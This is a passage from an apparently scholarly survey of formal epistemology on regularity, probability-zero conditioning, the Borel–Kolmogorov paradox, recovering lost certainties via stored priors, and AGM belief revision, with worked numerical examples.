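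Williamson's two coins, the second of which starts one toss later, can also cause a problem for an agent with conditional credences about endless runs of heads. Given that the first coin lands heads on every toss from its second on, the probability that it also landed heads on its first toss is 1/2. Suppose the first coin's run from its second toss is as likely as the second coin's run, given that at least one of them happens. Then the first coin's whole run is only half as likely as the second coin's, so the agent can't also treat those two runs as equally likely. Easwaran says in a note that an ordering based on conditional credences avoids the problem if the credences given that one or the other coin has a run are undefined. But then the agent couldn't update on learning that one of the coins has such a run, even though this is possible.

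Popper functions still have one clear advantage over hyperreals. Easwaran points out that one can construct Popper functions and layers explicitly, so his argument that a physical agent couldn't have hyperreal credences doesn't apply to them. He thinks whether layered credences are regular is mainly a matter of terminology. We could say that c has credence 0 because the first layer gives it that value, or that it has an "infinitesimal" credence because a later layer gives it a positive one.

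### Does zero have to mean impossible?

Easwaran suspects that many people accept regularity because of a simpler thought, which they rarely state as an argument. Credences measure an agent's confidence on a scale whose bottom is 0. If an agent gives 0 both to a contradiction and to the dart's hitting the centre, the scale seems to represent the agent as equally confident in both, although the agent isn't.

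1. An agent considers any doxastically possible proposition more likely than a contradiction.
2. If a rational agent considers A more likely than B, then P(A) is greater than P(B).
3. A contradiction has credence 0.
4. Therefore a rational agent gives every doxastically possible proposition a credence above 0.

DiBella defends a version of the first premise in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, where he notes that nearly all earlier arguments for regularity were about numerical probabilities. Easwaran accepts the first premise but rejects the second, which he calls an example of the "numerical fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a single number must represent everything about an agent's attitude to a proposition. The standard theory also represents the agent by the set Ω and by conditional credences, and either can distinguish the dart's hitting the centre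 from a contradiction.

He offers two ways to define "more likely".

- **By subset:** A is more likely than B if and only if P(A) is greater than P(B), or A is true in every possibility where B is true and in some others as well.
- **By conditional credence:** A is more likely than B if and only if P(A|A or B) is greater than P(B|A or B).

Both rank the dart's hitting the centre above a contradiction. The dart hits the centre in at least one possibility, while a contradiction is true in none. Conditional on one or the other being true, the dart's hitting the centre has credence 1 and the contradiction has credence 0.

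The orderings differ in other cases. Suppose one proposition is that the dart hits x or y, and another is that it hits a third point, z. Neither proposition includes the other and both have credence 0, so the subset ordering doesn't rank them. If the agent treats the three points alike, the conditional ordering ranks "x or y" higher, because given that the dart hits one of the three points, "x or y" has credence 2/3 and z has 1/3.

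But unlike the subset ordering, the conditional ordering does not rank the dart's landing somewhere on the board above its landing anywhere on the board except the centre, because both have credence 1 given that the dart lands on the board. An agent who is more confident that the dart will hit the centre than she is in a contradiction should presumably also be more confident that it will land on the board than that it will land on the board but miss the centre.

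De Finetti had proposed an ordering that handles this case. On his ordering, A is more likely than B if and only if A is more probable than B given that exactly one of them is true. The whole board and the board without its centre differ only at the centre, which belongs to the whole board, so the whole board is more likely.

### Thong's counterexample

In 2023 Thong showed that all three orderings leave out some comparisons. In the earlier example, one ticket wins if a dart lands from 0.1 to 0.2, and the other wins if it lands from 0.8 to 0.9. Removing the point 0.2 from the first interval should make the agent less confident that the dart will land there than in the second. But both intervals still have credence 0.1, each has credence 1/2 given that the dart lands in one of them, and neither includes the other. So none of the three orderings ranks the second interval higher.

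Thong assumes that the agent is equally confident in intervals of the same length, and more confident that the dart lands exactly on 0.2 than in a contradiction. He also assumes that adding the same proposition to both sides of a comparison leaves the comparison unchanged if that proposition is incompatible with both sides. These assumptions are consistent, since DiBella has defined an ordering that satisfies them all. Infinitesimals give the result Thong wants, because removing the point 0.2 would lower the first interval's probability by an infinitesimal.

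Thong suggests that someone who prefers real-valued credences could keep only one direction of each definition. If A has a higher credence than B given "A or B", the agent is more confident in A than in B, but it may also be more confident in A when the two conditional credences are equal. The numbers and sets would then only partly describe the agent's confidence.

One could also deny that the agent is equally confident in the two original intervals. Easwaran said that our intuition about Williamson's coins supports only "neither more nor less likely", and he could say the same about the intervals. The agent then needn't be more confident in the second interval than in the first with 0.2 removed. But two intervals of the same length are about as clear a case of equal likelihood as there is, so this reply seems hard to accept.

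Thong concludes that Easwaran's attack on the argument from what zero means is unsuccessful. That seems too strong. To reject the second premise, Easwaran needs only one case in which an agent considers A more likely than B without giving A a higher credence, not a definition that covers every such case. The dart's hitting the centre is still such a case for anyone who accepts real-valued credences, and Ω explains the difference. Thong's example does refute the further idea that these orderings capture everything about an agent's confidence.

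### Four claims that can't all be true

A better definition might have avoided the counterexample. *Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) shows more generally that the following four claims are inconsistent.

1. Rational credences are real numbers.
2. Whether a rational agent is more confident in A than in B depends only on suitable relations between the sets, on suitable inequalities between its conditional or unconditional credences, or on both.
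3. If an agent's credence in A given "A or B" is higher than its credence in B given "A or B", the agent is more confident in A.
4. In a lottery on the natural numbers, there are two particular ways of ranking the events such that a rational agent could adopt either one.

Two agents who rank odd and even winning numbers differently illustrate the conflict. Both consider every ticket equally likely. The first matches ticket 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, and is equally confident in an odd winner and an even one. The second sets ticket 1 aside, matches 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on, and is equally confident in an even winner and an odd winner other than 1. It is therefore more confident in an odd winner than in an even one. Both rankings are coherent, and Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers's theory allows either, depending on whether the ultrafilter counts the even or the odd stages as large.

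Now suppose that both agents have real-valued credences.

1. By claim 3, an agent who is equally confident in two tickets must have equal credences in them, given that one of the two wins. There are infinitely many tickets, so each has an unconditional credence of 0.
2. The first agent is equally confident in odd and even. By claim 3 its credences in them are equal, so each is 1/2.
3. The second agent is equally confident in an even winner and an odd winner other than 1. Its credences in these are equal given that ticket 1 doesn't win. Since ticket 1 has credence 0, this agent's credences in odd and even are also 1/2.
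4. The sets of odd and even numbers are the same for both agents. So if a comparison may depend only on the two sets and the agent's credences in them, claim 2 requires both agents to rank odd and even in the same way. They don't.

The example doesn't rule out every version of claim 2, because a definition could also use the agent's credences in other propositions. But it shows why real-valued credences are a problem, since the two agents differ by a single ticket, which has credence 0.

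A defender of infinitesimals can drop claim 1. The first agent then gives odd and even exactly 1/2 each, and the second gives odd an infinitesimal more. Easwaran, Hájek and de Finetti want to keep real-valued credences, so they would have to drop one of the other claims. Claim 3 is hard to give up, because without it an agent could have a higher credence in A than in B, given that at least one of them is true, without being more confident in A than in B.

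Dropping claim 2 means treating comparisons of confidence as a fact about the agent beyond Ω and its credences. This conflicts with Easwaran's aim of making the distinctions with the standard theory's existing parts. Alternatively, he could drop claim 4 and say that a rational agent shouldn't adopt either ranking, because nothing about a fair lottery favours one way of matching the tickets over the other. Such an agent would consider an odd winner neither more nor less likely than an even one, but not exactly as likely either. It could still regard every ticket as a possible winner and use its conditional credences to update when it learned which one had won.

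## Conditioning on exact measurements

Scientists routinely learn things that had probability zero. A length or a waiting time can take any value in a continuous range, so if we treat a reading as exact, its probability beforehand was zero. Statisticians update on such readings using probability densities. Kolmogorov's general definition of conditional probability, from the fifth chapter of his 1933 book, explains why this works. But on his definition, the probability of A given B depends on what the agent might have learned instead of B.

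### Readings and densities

Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, give an example that could describe the life of a light bulb. The bulb has an unknown failure rate r per year, and the agent's prior density for r is 4r × e^(−2r). Given r, the density of a lifetime of y years is r × e^(−ry). Every exact lifetime has probability 0, so the ratio formula gives no update. But one can divide densities instead:

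density of r given y = (prior density of r × density of y given r) / (overall density of y)

This works out as ½(y + 2)³ × r² × e^(−(y + 2)r).

Suppose the bulb lasts exactly 8 years. The density at r = 0.2, which means one failure every five years on average, rises from about 0.54 to 2.7. If the agent had instead tested 100 such bulbs and found an average life of five years, the density there would have risen to about 20. The probability that r is exactly 0.2 stays at 0, but the probability that r lies between 0.19 and 0.21 rises from about 0.01 to 0.05 after the one bulb, and to nearly 0.4 after the 100 bulbs.

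In other cases an exact measurement does raise a hypothesis's probability above 0. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad 2026) considers a number X drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, where the agent observes only X². If X² is exactly 4, then X is either 2 or −2. By symmetry, each now has probability 1/2, although both started at 0.

Using densities can give the wrong answer when an exact result has positive probability on one hypothesis but not on another. In another of Saad's examples, a fair coin flip determines how a number is generated. On tails, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and on heads it is either 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each. The number turns out to be exactly 1. Many programs for statistical inference would multiply the prior for tails by a density of 1 and the prior for heads by a probability of 1/2, which gives heads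 a probability of 1/3. The correct probability of heads is 1, because on tails the number had probability 0 of being exactly 1.

### Kolmogorov's definition

Kolmogorov starts with a partition, a family of possible results of which exactly one will occur, such as all the possible lifetimes of the bulb. For each result y, we need a probability function that gives every proposition A a value P(A|y). For any set of results that has a probability, the sum of P(A|y) over the set, weighted by the probability of each y, must equal the probability that A is true and the result is in the set. With a continuous range of results, the sum is an integral.

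This condition gives the ratio formula when a result has positive probability, and dividing densities satisfies it when the quantities have a joint density. Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that suitable values exist for propositions about finitely many measured quantities if the probabilities are countably additive.

P(A) is therefore an average of the values P(A|y), so it can't be lower or higher than all of them. Credences with this property are conglomerable over the family of results. In Lindley's puzzle about the fair lottery, the agent's credence in an even winner is 1/2, but it would be 1/3 given any of the groups of three tickets, so conglomerability fails. Hill and Lane proved in 1985 that if there are only countably many possibilities, conglomerability is equivalent to countable additivity.

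Kolmogorov's condition also limits when an exact measurement can raise a hypothesis's probability above 0. If P(A) = 0, the values P(A|y) average to 0. None of them is negative, so they are all 0, except perhaps for a set of results that together have probability 0. An agent with credence 0 in A therefore gives probability 1 to its credence in A still being 0 after the measurement. In the example with X², the agent is certain that the probabilities of two values of X will rise from 0 to 1/2 each, but it gives probability 0 to those values being 2 and −2, or any other pair named beforehand.

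Even with exact measurements, a physicist who has reason to single out a value in advance, such as the exponent 2 in the law of gravity, still needs to give it a positive prior probability.

The definition doesn't fully determine the update for each reading, because changing P(A|y) for a single y of probability 0 leaves all the integrals the same. Yan and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the posterior density for a lifetime of exactly 42 with e^(−r), which has nothing to do with the evidence. They consider such changes trivial, since the lifetime has probability 0 of being exactly 42. That is a good answer for someone choosing a statistical method in advance, but it is less satisfying for an agent who has just read 42, because Kolmogorov's condition rules out no response to that one reading.

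Easwaran suggests that if a continuous joint density generates the agent's credences, we can require the agent to use it, because no other continuous density generates them. But he sees no good reason to think that a continuous density always exists. He concludes that unconditional credences almost determine the conditional ones, and leaves open whether a further condition could make them do so completely.

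### One line, two answers

Suppose a point lies somewhere on the Earth's surface, with equal areas equally likely, and an agent learns that the point is on the Greenwich meridian, the line from the North Pole to the South Pole that passes through London. How likely is the point to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

The agent might have used an instrument that measures longitude to within a small angle. The agent then knows that the point lies in a thin wedge between two meridians. A wedge one degree across is about 111 km wide at the equator and 56 km wide at latitude 60°, and it narrows to nothing at the poles. The share of a wedge's area within φ degrees of the equator is sin φ. Since sin 30° is 1/2, half of the area lies within 30° of the equator, so the answer is 1/2 however thin the wedge is.

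Another instrument might show that the point is within a small distance of the meridian, and so lies in a strip of even width. The meridian spans 180 degrees of latitude, 60 of which are within 30 degrees of the equator. The probability that the point lies in that range therefore approaches 1/3 as the strip gets thinner.

| Given the meridian | Thin wedges | Even strips |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30° of the equator | 1/2 | 1/3 |
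| More than 60° from the equator | 0.13 | 1/3 |
| Band around the equator with probability 1/2 | 30° south to 30° north | 45° south to 45° north |

The wedges and the strips shrink to the same line, so they seem to give two different probabilities conditional on the same proposition. This is called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Joseph Bertrand had mentioned the problem by 1889.

Kolmogorov explains that the line belongs to two families, one of which consists of all the meridians. (They share the poles, but we can leave those out.) Turning the globe on its axis can move any meridian onto any other, so we would expect the answer to be the same for each. Half of the Earth's surface is within 30 degrees of the equator, so by conglomerability that answer must be 1/2. If it were 1/3, the agent could predict that learning the longitude would lower its credence from 1/2 to 1/3, whatever the longitude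 turned out to be.

The other family uses new poles on the equator, 90 degrees east and west of Greenwich. The Greenwich meridian is half of the new equator, and its family consists of halves of the new circles of latitude, which run parallel to it. The half-circles close to the new poles lie entirely within 30 degrees of the old equator, so the probability given any of them is 1. The average over the family can therefore be 1/2 even though the probability given the Greenwich meridian is only 1/3.

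The same problem arises on a flat surface. Suppose an agent learns that two independent quantities, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, are equal. The probability that both lie within 0.5 of zero is about 52% if the agent found that their difference is 0, but about 22% if it found that their ratio is 1. A ratio close to 1 allows a larger difference between large values than between small ones, so treating equality as the limit of ratios close to 1 gives more weight to values further from zero.

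### How the agent learned it

Easwaran has defended Kolmogorov's account since his 2008 dissertation. He accepts that the probability of a proposition given some evidence also depends on the family from which the evidence came. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had objected in 1986 that this dependence is "unacceptable from the point of view of the statistician", who has to update on the information received. Someone who learns that two quantities are equal doesn't seem to learn anything about a family.

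Easwaran answers that the family matters even in elementary cases. Two of three prisoners will die in the morning, and prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will. The guard names prisoner 1. If prisoner 3 conditionalises on "prisoner 1 will die", his probability of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But the guard could instead have said that prisoner 2 will die, and both statements might have been true, so they don't form a partition. The partition consists of "the guard names 1" and "the guard names 2". If the guard chooses at random when both will die, conditionalising on "the guard names 1" leaves prisoner 3's probability of survival at 1/3.

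In a scientific experiment, the set-up determines the possible results, so the agent usually knows the family. Easwaran notes that some philosophers deny that evidence always comes from a partition. The case is harder for him when someone simply tells the agent that the point is on the Greenwich meridian. But the agent can then conditionalise on having received this report, which is a finite string of words and could have positive probability. To do so, the agent needs a view about how the speaker would have found out, which again raises the question of which instrument the speaker used.

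Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, also defends Kolmogorov, but explains the paradox by how an agent represents the evidence. He compares it to Gottlob Frege's puzzles about names. Someone can rationally have different beliefs about the morning star and the evening star, though both are Venus. Likewise, an agent could rationally have different credences given "the longitude is 0" and given "the distance from the meridian is 0". Easwaran doubts this explanation, because the two answers still differ when everyone knows that the descriptions pick out the same line. The example with the instruments supports him, since a person who knows all about the globe should still respond differently to a thin wedge and an even strip.

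One can also add a principle that selects a single answer. In *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025) ask the agent first to specify how to measure the distance between possibilities, and then to update.

1. Consider every probability function on which the average squared distance from the evidence (the meridian, for example) is at most some small number.
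2. Choose the one that departs least from the prior, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability function differs from another.
3. Let the small number shrink to 0, and take the limit of the chosen functions as the new credences.

They prove that there is at most one such limit once the agent has chosen a measure of distance. For the globe, measuring distance along the ground gives 1/3, while measuring it on a flat map with latitude and longitude as coordinates gives 1/2.

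This makes the choice explicit, but the analyst still has to make it. Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated an object with a random orientation to test what happens when an analyst chooses wrongly. One instrument showed that the object's heading was close to a given direction, and a noisy sensor recorded its full orientation. Two analysts then each gave a range that was supposed to contain the object's tilt 90% of the time. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, the ranges were reliable when the analyst measured distance in the same way as the instrument. The other analyst's ranges could be unreliable, and the gap between the two analysts grew with the sensor's noise. The simulations covered two kinds of instrument, and neither way of measuring distance was right for both.

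Yan and colleagues object to earlier geometric proposals, arguing that an event should have a meaning in probability without being placed in a Euclidean space. The objection is fair when the distance is chosen for mathematical convenience. It is weaker when the distance describes an instrument's errors, but then the distance serves much the same purpose as Kolmogorov's family, and both require the agent to know something about how it got the evidence.

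### What limits can and cannot do

Approaching an exact reading through smaller and smaller intervals often works. Yan and colleagues show that if the densities involved vary continuously, conditioning on y lying in an ever smaller interval converges to the result of dividing densities. This works because the intervals come from the measured quantity itself. A bare proposition of probability 0 has no such intervals, and different ways of approaching it can have different limits.

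It doesn't help to turn the bare proposition into a quantity, such as one that equals 1 if the point is on the meridian and 0 if not. The family then has only two members, and the meridian has probability 0, so Kolmogorov's condition puts no limit on the probabilities given the meridian. Kolmogorov wrote that conditional probability given an "isolated hypothesis whose probability equals 0 is inadmissible".

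Saad proves that limits can't give us all the conditional probabilities at once, even after we have chosen how to approach the evidence. Let E be the proposition that the point is on the meridian, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the propositions that it is in thinner and thinner wedges around the meridian. Then we can't define P(A|E) as the limit of P(A|Eₙ) for every A.

1. E has probability 0 given each wedge, so P(E|E) would be 0.
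2. For any wedge, all the later wedges lie inside it, so its probability given E would be 1.
3. E is what remains when the wedges have shrunk completely, so by countable additivity P(E|E) would also have to be 1.

Saad concludes that the limits don't in general form a probability function. But the proof applies only if we take the limit for every proposition, including E. Trésor and Lukashchuk's definition requires only that the averages of continuous quantities converge, which is enough to determine a probability function that gives E probability 1. The value of 1/2 that the wedges give for being near the equator is therefore legitimate, but we can't use the same limit to calculate the probability of the meridian itself.

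Limits can also depend on an arbitrary choice of units or tolerances. Saad discusses a program that simulates a coin toss to decide whether to measure a person's height or weight, then conditions on the result being either a height of 2 metres or a weight of 90 kilograms. One can find the probability that it measured height by allowing a small tolerance around each value and shrinking both tolerances together. But if the height tolerance starts at one centimetre instead of one millimetre, with the same starting tolerance for weight, the odds that the program measured height are ten times as high, and they remain so however small the tolerances become.

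According to Saad, the problem arises because there is no single quantity that the program observes. "Height 2 or weight 90" overlaps with "height 1 or weight 90", much as the two statements about the prisoners overlap, so such results don't form a partition. Someone who had actually taken the measurement would know whether it was a height or a weight, and could update on the reading without comparing the tolerances.

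### One value for each proposition

A Popper function has only one value for P(A|B), however the agent learned B. In the globe example, the agent's credence that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2 before it learns the longitude. Conditional on any meridian, the natural value is 1/3, because it treats all parts of a great circle alike. With that choice, the agent's credences aren't conglomerable over the meridians.

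A bookmaker could take advantage of this. Suppose a bet pays $6 if the point is within 30 degrees of the equator. The agent values it at $3 now and at $2 after learning the longitude. It will buy the bet for $2.90 and, whatever longitude it learns, sell it back for $2.10. The agent is certain to lose 80 cents, even though it considered both prices favourable. Easwaran's reply to the betting argument for regularity, that bets at exactly fair prices shouldn't count, therefore doesn't help here. Rescorla proved in 2018 that an agent with conglomerable credences is safe from this kind of sure loss.

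An agent who tries to keep one value for each proposition by choosing 1/2 for the meridians faces a difficulty, because any great circle through the poles also belongs to families of meridians with other poles, and each family would concentrate the probability around different points. Easwaran describes a way to satisfy conglomerability for all these families at once, using the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis (or a weaker assumption). It orders the points on the globe and treats the earliest point on each great circle as that circle's pole. Each family then has the wrong values for some of its meridians, but those meridians have a total probability of 0. The result is extremely asymmetrical and doesn't work for circles of latitude. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane have proved more generally that this kind of conditional probability fails to be conglomerable for some partition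 if the uncountably many points each have probability 0 but together have probability 1.

Defenders of a single value can say that conglomerability isn't a requirement of rationality. Easwaran grants that one can reject both the betting argument and his own argument that conglomerable updating maximises expected accuracy. He thinks failures of conglomerability may matter less for objective chances than for credences. But changing the interpretation or axioms of probability doesn't remove the paradox. *The Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox Is Your Paradox Too* (2022) argues that it also arises for chances in physics, and is a puzzle for everyone, whatever formalism they prefer.

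For measurements, Kolmogorov's account seems better. The instrument supplies the family of possible readings, and it would be strange for a scientist to know in advance that every one of them would lower the probability of the same hypothesis. The account is harder to apply to a fair lottery on the natural numbers. Giving every ticket probability 0 violates countable additivity, and every proof Easwaran knows of for the existence of Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities assumes countable additivity. An agent who takes that lottery seriously and wants real-valued credences may have to use something like a Popper function and accept some failures of conglomerability.

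## Recovering what earlier learning ruled out

Even an agent with regular starting credences can become certain of something false, as the agent who misread the die did. Rescorla gives the example of a scientist who conditionalises on the result of an experiment and later finds out that a laboratory assistant misreported it. To recover, the scientist needs information that conditionalising destroys.

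Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses S, X and Y is true, and that an agent gives them credences of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. When it learns S, these become 1, 0 and 0. The agent used to consider X nine times as likely as Y, but an agent that started with 0.05 in each would have the same credences after learning S. If S turns out to be false, the first agent's current credences don't favour X over Y.

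In *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory* (1983), Skyrms points out that an agent that conditionalises loses information like this every time it learns something. An agent that might need to take back what it learned has to keep the information somewhere. It may also want the lost ratios for other purposes, such as judging what would have been true if S had been false.

### Three kinds of memory

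Skyrms credits one method to Bill Tait. Each proposition gets a pair, made up of whatever the agent assigned to it before and its current probability. After the agent learns S, X has the pair (0.09, 0) and Y has (0.01, 0). If the agent then learns not-S, which now has probability 0, it goes back to the most recent assignment that gave not-S a positive probability. X was nine times as likely as Y in that assignment, so their new credences are 0.9 and 0.1. The pair for X becomes ((0.09, 0), 0.9), which still records the mistake.

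Skyrms calls this a perfect memory, but one that requires an old agent to store an enormous amount of detail. After 10,000 lessons, the agent would have to store 10,001 numbers for every proposition.

Another method is to stop short of certainty. On learning S, the agent uses Jeffrey's rule to leave a small remainder, say 0.001, on not-S, and divides it between X and Y in the old ratio, giving X 0.0009 and Y 0.0001. This needs no extra storage, and ordinary evidence can then correct the mistake. Evidence 10,000 times as likely on X as on S or Y would raise X to about 0.9.

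Skyrms finds two drawbacks. First, the agent may be unable to tell a number it keeps as a memory from a credence that really is that small. Second, the memory is short-term. After a few lessons, he says, the ratios among possibilities that every lesson excluded are "hopelessly lost". This would be too strong if the arithmetic were exact, because each lesson multiplies X and Y by the same factor and so preserves their ratio. But the credences shrink quickly, so an agent that stores a limited number of decimal places soon loses the ratio. Suppose each further lesson had a credence of one half before the agent learned it, and also excludes X and Y. Each lesson then divides both credences by 500. If the agent stores twelve decimal places, after three more lessons it has 7 trillionths for X and 1 trillionth for Y, and after a fourth it has 0 for both.

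An infinitesimal remainder i avoids both drawbacks. After learning S, the agent has credence 0.9i in X and 0.1i in Y, which it can't confuse with ordinary small credences. If it then learns something else that excludes X and Y, those credences fall to multiples of i² but keep their 9-to-1 ratio. The agent has to choose i arbitrarily, since there is no largest order of infinitesimals to start from. Skyrms likes the theoretical simplicity of this method, but says that it reduces the question of building such a system to "the status of a joke". The method also loses the main practical benefit of a real-valued remainder, because evidence of ordinary positive probability leaves the credence in X infinitesimal.

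Skyrms's remaining suggestion is that the agent keep a diary containing its original credences and a list of everything it has learned. Whenever it needs a credence, it conditionalises the original credences on the whole list. To correct an error, it deletes the mistaken item and recalculates.

The methods differ most when the agent withdraws S without learning that S is false, such as when the assistant admits inventing the reading.

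| Method | S, X and Y after learning S | If it then learns not-S | If it only withdraws S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditionalising | 1, 0, 0 | Undefined | No way back |
| Tait's pairs | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 |
| Remainder of 0.001 | 0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001 | 0.001, 0.8991, 0.0999 | The original 0.9 is lost |
| Infinitesimal remainder | 1 − i, 0.9i, 0.1i | i, 0.9(1 − i), 0.1(1 − i) | The original 0.9 is lost |
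| Diary | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 (after deleting S) | 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 |

A remainder preserves the ratio of X to Y, but it overwrites the odds of S against the other two. Tait's pairs preserve everything about the agent's earlier credences, but not what it learned. Suppose the agent learns S and then T. Once it is certain of S, learning T has the same effect as learning "T is true or S is false", so the stored credences are the same in both cases. If the agent later withdraws S, it can't tell from those credences whether it should still believe T. It can tell from the diary, which lists T separately.

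An old agent would need a very long diary, though Skyrms thinks the problem is no worse than with the other methods. Sometimes a summary is enough. Suppose an agent spreads its credence evenly over the possible biases of a coin and then sees 14 heads in 20 tosses. These two totals determine all its credences about the bias, and its credence in heads on the next toss is 15/22, or about 0.68. If it discovers that ten of those tosses, with nine heads, came from a different coin, it can subtract them, which leaves five heads in ten tosses and lowers its credence in heads to 1/2.

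Such a summary has limits. The agent must have kept separate totals for the ten bad tosses, and the totals don't record the order of the results. An agent who later wonders whether the coin was alternating between heads and tails will have thrown away the relevant evidence.

To use the diary, an agent must also choose original credences. Skyrms regards this as a problem for anyone who doubts that rationality determines the choice. Deleting evidence also can't revive a hypothesis that had credence 0 from the start.

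### Updating from a stored prior

The diary uses the same formula as Lewis, who writes an agent's present credence function as C(–|E), where C is a reasonable initial credence function and E is the agent's total evidence. As long as the evidence only grows, this gives the same results as conditionalising step by step. When an item drops out of E, only Lewis's formula gives the new credences. Lewis did not propose the formula as a way to correct errors, and he assumed that the agent always learns by conditionalising. But he claimed only that this is one reasonable way to learn, and left open whether there are others.

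In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham turns the formula into an updating rule under which an agent's credences at any time should equal its "ur-priors" conditional on its evidence at that time. He traces rules of this form back to Carnap in 1950 and counts Skyrms's diary and proposals by Isaac Levi and Timothy Williamson as examples. Defenders of these rules disagree about whether ur-priors are the agent's actual first credences, the credences it should have with no evidence, or its standards for judging evidence. Meacham favours a version based on evidential standards.

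One of his arguments concerns mistakes in updating. Suppose the agent learns not-S, but miscalculates and gives X and Y credences of 0.5 each instead of 0.9 and 0.1. It then learns something twice as likely on Y as on X. If it conditionalises its current credences, its credence in X falls to 1/3. If it instead conditionalises its original credences on both pieces of evidence, its credence in X is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, the same as it would have been without the mistake.

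Ordinary conditionalisation does not help the agent here. If the rule applies only to the latest credences, the agent carries the error forward. If it applies between any two times, the agent must have a credence of both 1/3 and 0.82. A weaker rule would require the agent either to conditionalise its current credences or never to have had them, but it is too late for the second option. Meacham grants that one could reserve conditionalisation for ideal agents who never make errors, but an agent who has made one still needs a rule, and a stored prior provides it.

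An agent can also lose certainties without any error. Michael Titelbaum's *Quitting Certainties* (2013) develops the Certainty-Loss Framework for cases such as memory loss. Under its updating rule, for any two times, the agent's earlier credences, conditional on whatever it is certain of only at the later time, should equal its later credences, conditional on whatever it is certain of only at the earlier time. Suppose the agent has no evidence in the morning, learns S at noon and has forgotten it by evening. Its certainties are then the same as in the morning, so its credences should return to 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The stored prior gives the same result.

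These rules determine the agent's credences given its evidence, but not which items belong on the list. If the scientist's list contains both "the reading was 7" and "the reading was not 7", the total evidence is a contradiction, and the rules define no credences until the scientist deletes something.

### When evidence contradicts a certainty

For cases where an agent gives up a certainty, Easwaran points to the theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory, known as AGM after their initials, represents an agent by the set of sentences it accepts and everything that follows from them, without degrees of belief. When the agent learns A, it moves to a new set. The eight postulates for this change amount to the following requirements.

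- The new set includes everything that follows from it.
- The new set contains A.
- If A is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent just adds A and draws the consequences.
- The new set is consistent, unless A itself is a contradiction.
- Logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same new set.
- If B is consistent with the agent's beliefs after it learns A, then learning "A and B" has the same effect as learning A and adding B.

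Suppose the scientist believes that the assistant reported a 7 and that the report was accurate, and so believes that the reading was 7. On learning that it wasn't, the scientist has to give up at least one of the first two beliefs. Logic doesn't determine which one, and in AGM the choice depends on how firmly the scientist holds each belief. Adam Grove showed in 1988 that one can describe any revision that satisfies the postulates by ranking the possibilities from most to least plausible. After learning A, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible possibilities where A is true. If the scientist finds a misreport more plausible than having misheard the assistant, the scientist will still believe that the assistant reported a 7.

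The ranking works like the layers of a lexicographic probability without the numbers inside each layer. It therefore can't represent credences of 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y when the agent with S, X and Y gives up S. If X and Y have the same rank, the agent believes only that one of them is true, not that X is nine times as likely as Y. If X ranks higher, the agent concludes that X is true and rules out Y.

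Belief revision can use probabilities without giving up the AGM postulates. Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*, treat conditioning as a form of belief revision. They prove that all the AGM postulates hold for full conditional probabilities, which have a value given every possible event. In their more general framework, which allows imprecise credences, one postulate can fail. It requires an agent to simply add any new information that is consistent with its beliefs, but learning something can make credences less precise.

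An agent with suitable conditional credences can give up a certainty in an orderly way, but it still needs a basis for those credences. Rescorla has the agent condition on not-S using Kolmogorov's account, which puts no limit on credences given a single proposition of probability 0. A 1-to-9 ratio would therefore satisfy that account as well as 9-to-1. Rescorla adds further norms to constrain these credences, and acknowledges that some cases of lost certainty still fall outside his own account.

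The AGM postulates also cover only one revision at a time. They constrain the agent's new beliefs but not its new ranking, which it will need for the next revision. An agent that conditionalises its layers and discards the possibilities the evidence excluded can satisfy the postulates once but cannot recover those possibilities later. To keep revising, it should leave the original ranking or conditional credences unchanged and apply them to a corrected list of evidence, as in Skyrms's diary.

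The requirement to accept the new information is also questionable. If a careful assistant reported 7 and a careless one now reports 5, the scientist should perhaps keep the 7. The safest course is to conditionalise on the fact that each assistant made a report, and treat the accuracy of both reports as uncertain. The scientist can then revise the estimate of the reading by ordinary conditionalisation, and will rarely need to delete anything.

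### Choosing a new prior after a surprise

The economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for an agent whose evidence makes it doubt its prior. He set it out in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, first as a working paper (Ortoleva 2010) and then in a final version in the *American Economic Review* (Ortoleva 2012). The agent has several candidate priors, a probability for each, and a threshold. It begins by using only the most probable candidate. When it receives information, it does the following.

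1. If the prior in use gave the information a probability above the threshold, the agent conditionalises that prior as usual.
2. Otherwise, it goes back to the full set of candidates and multiplies the probability of each by the probability that candidate gave to the information.
3. It chooses the candidate with the highest result and conditionalises that one on the information.

Suppose an agent has three candidate views of a coin: that it is fair, that it lands heads 80% of the time, and that it always lands heads. Their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent starts out treating the coin as fair, and reconsiders if the results have a probability below a threshold of 0.01 on that view. Six heads in a row have a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016, so it keeps treating the coin as fair. Seven have a probability of about 0.008, so it reconsiders. It multiplies each candidate's initial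 probability by the probability of seven heads if that candidate is true. The results are about 0.005 for the fair coin, 0.042 for the 80% coin and 0.1 for "always heads", so the agent switches to "always heads", which has the highest product.

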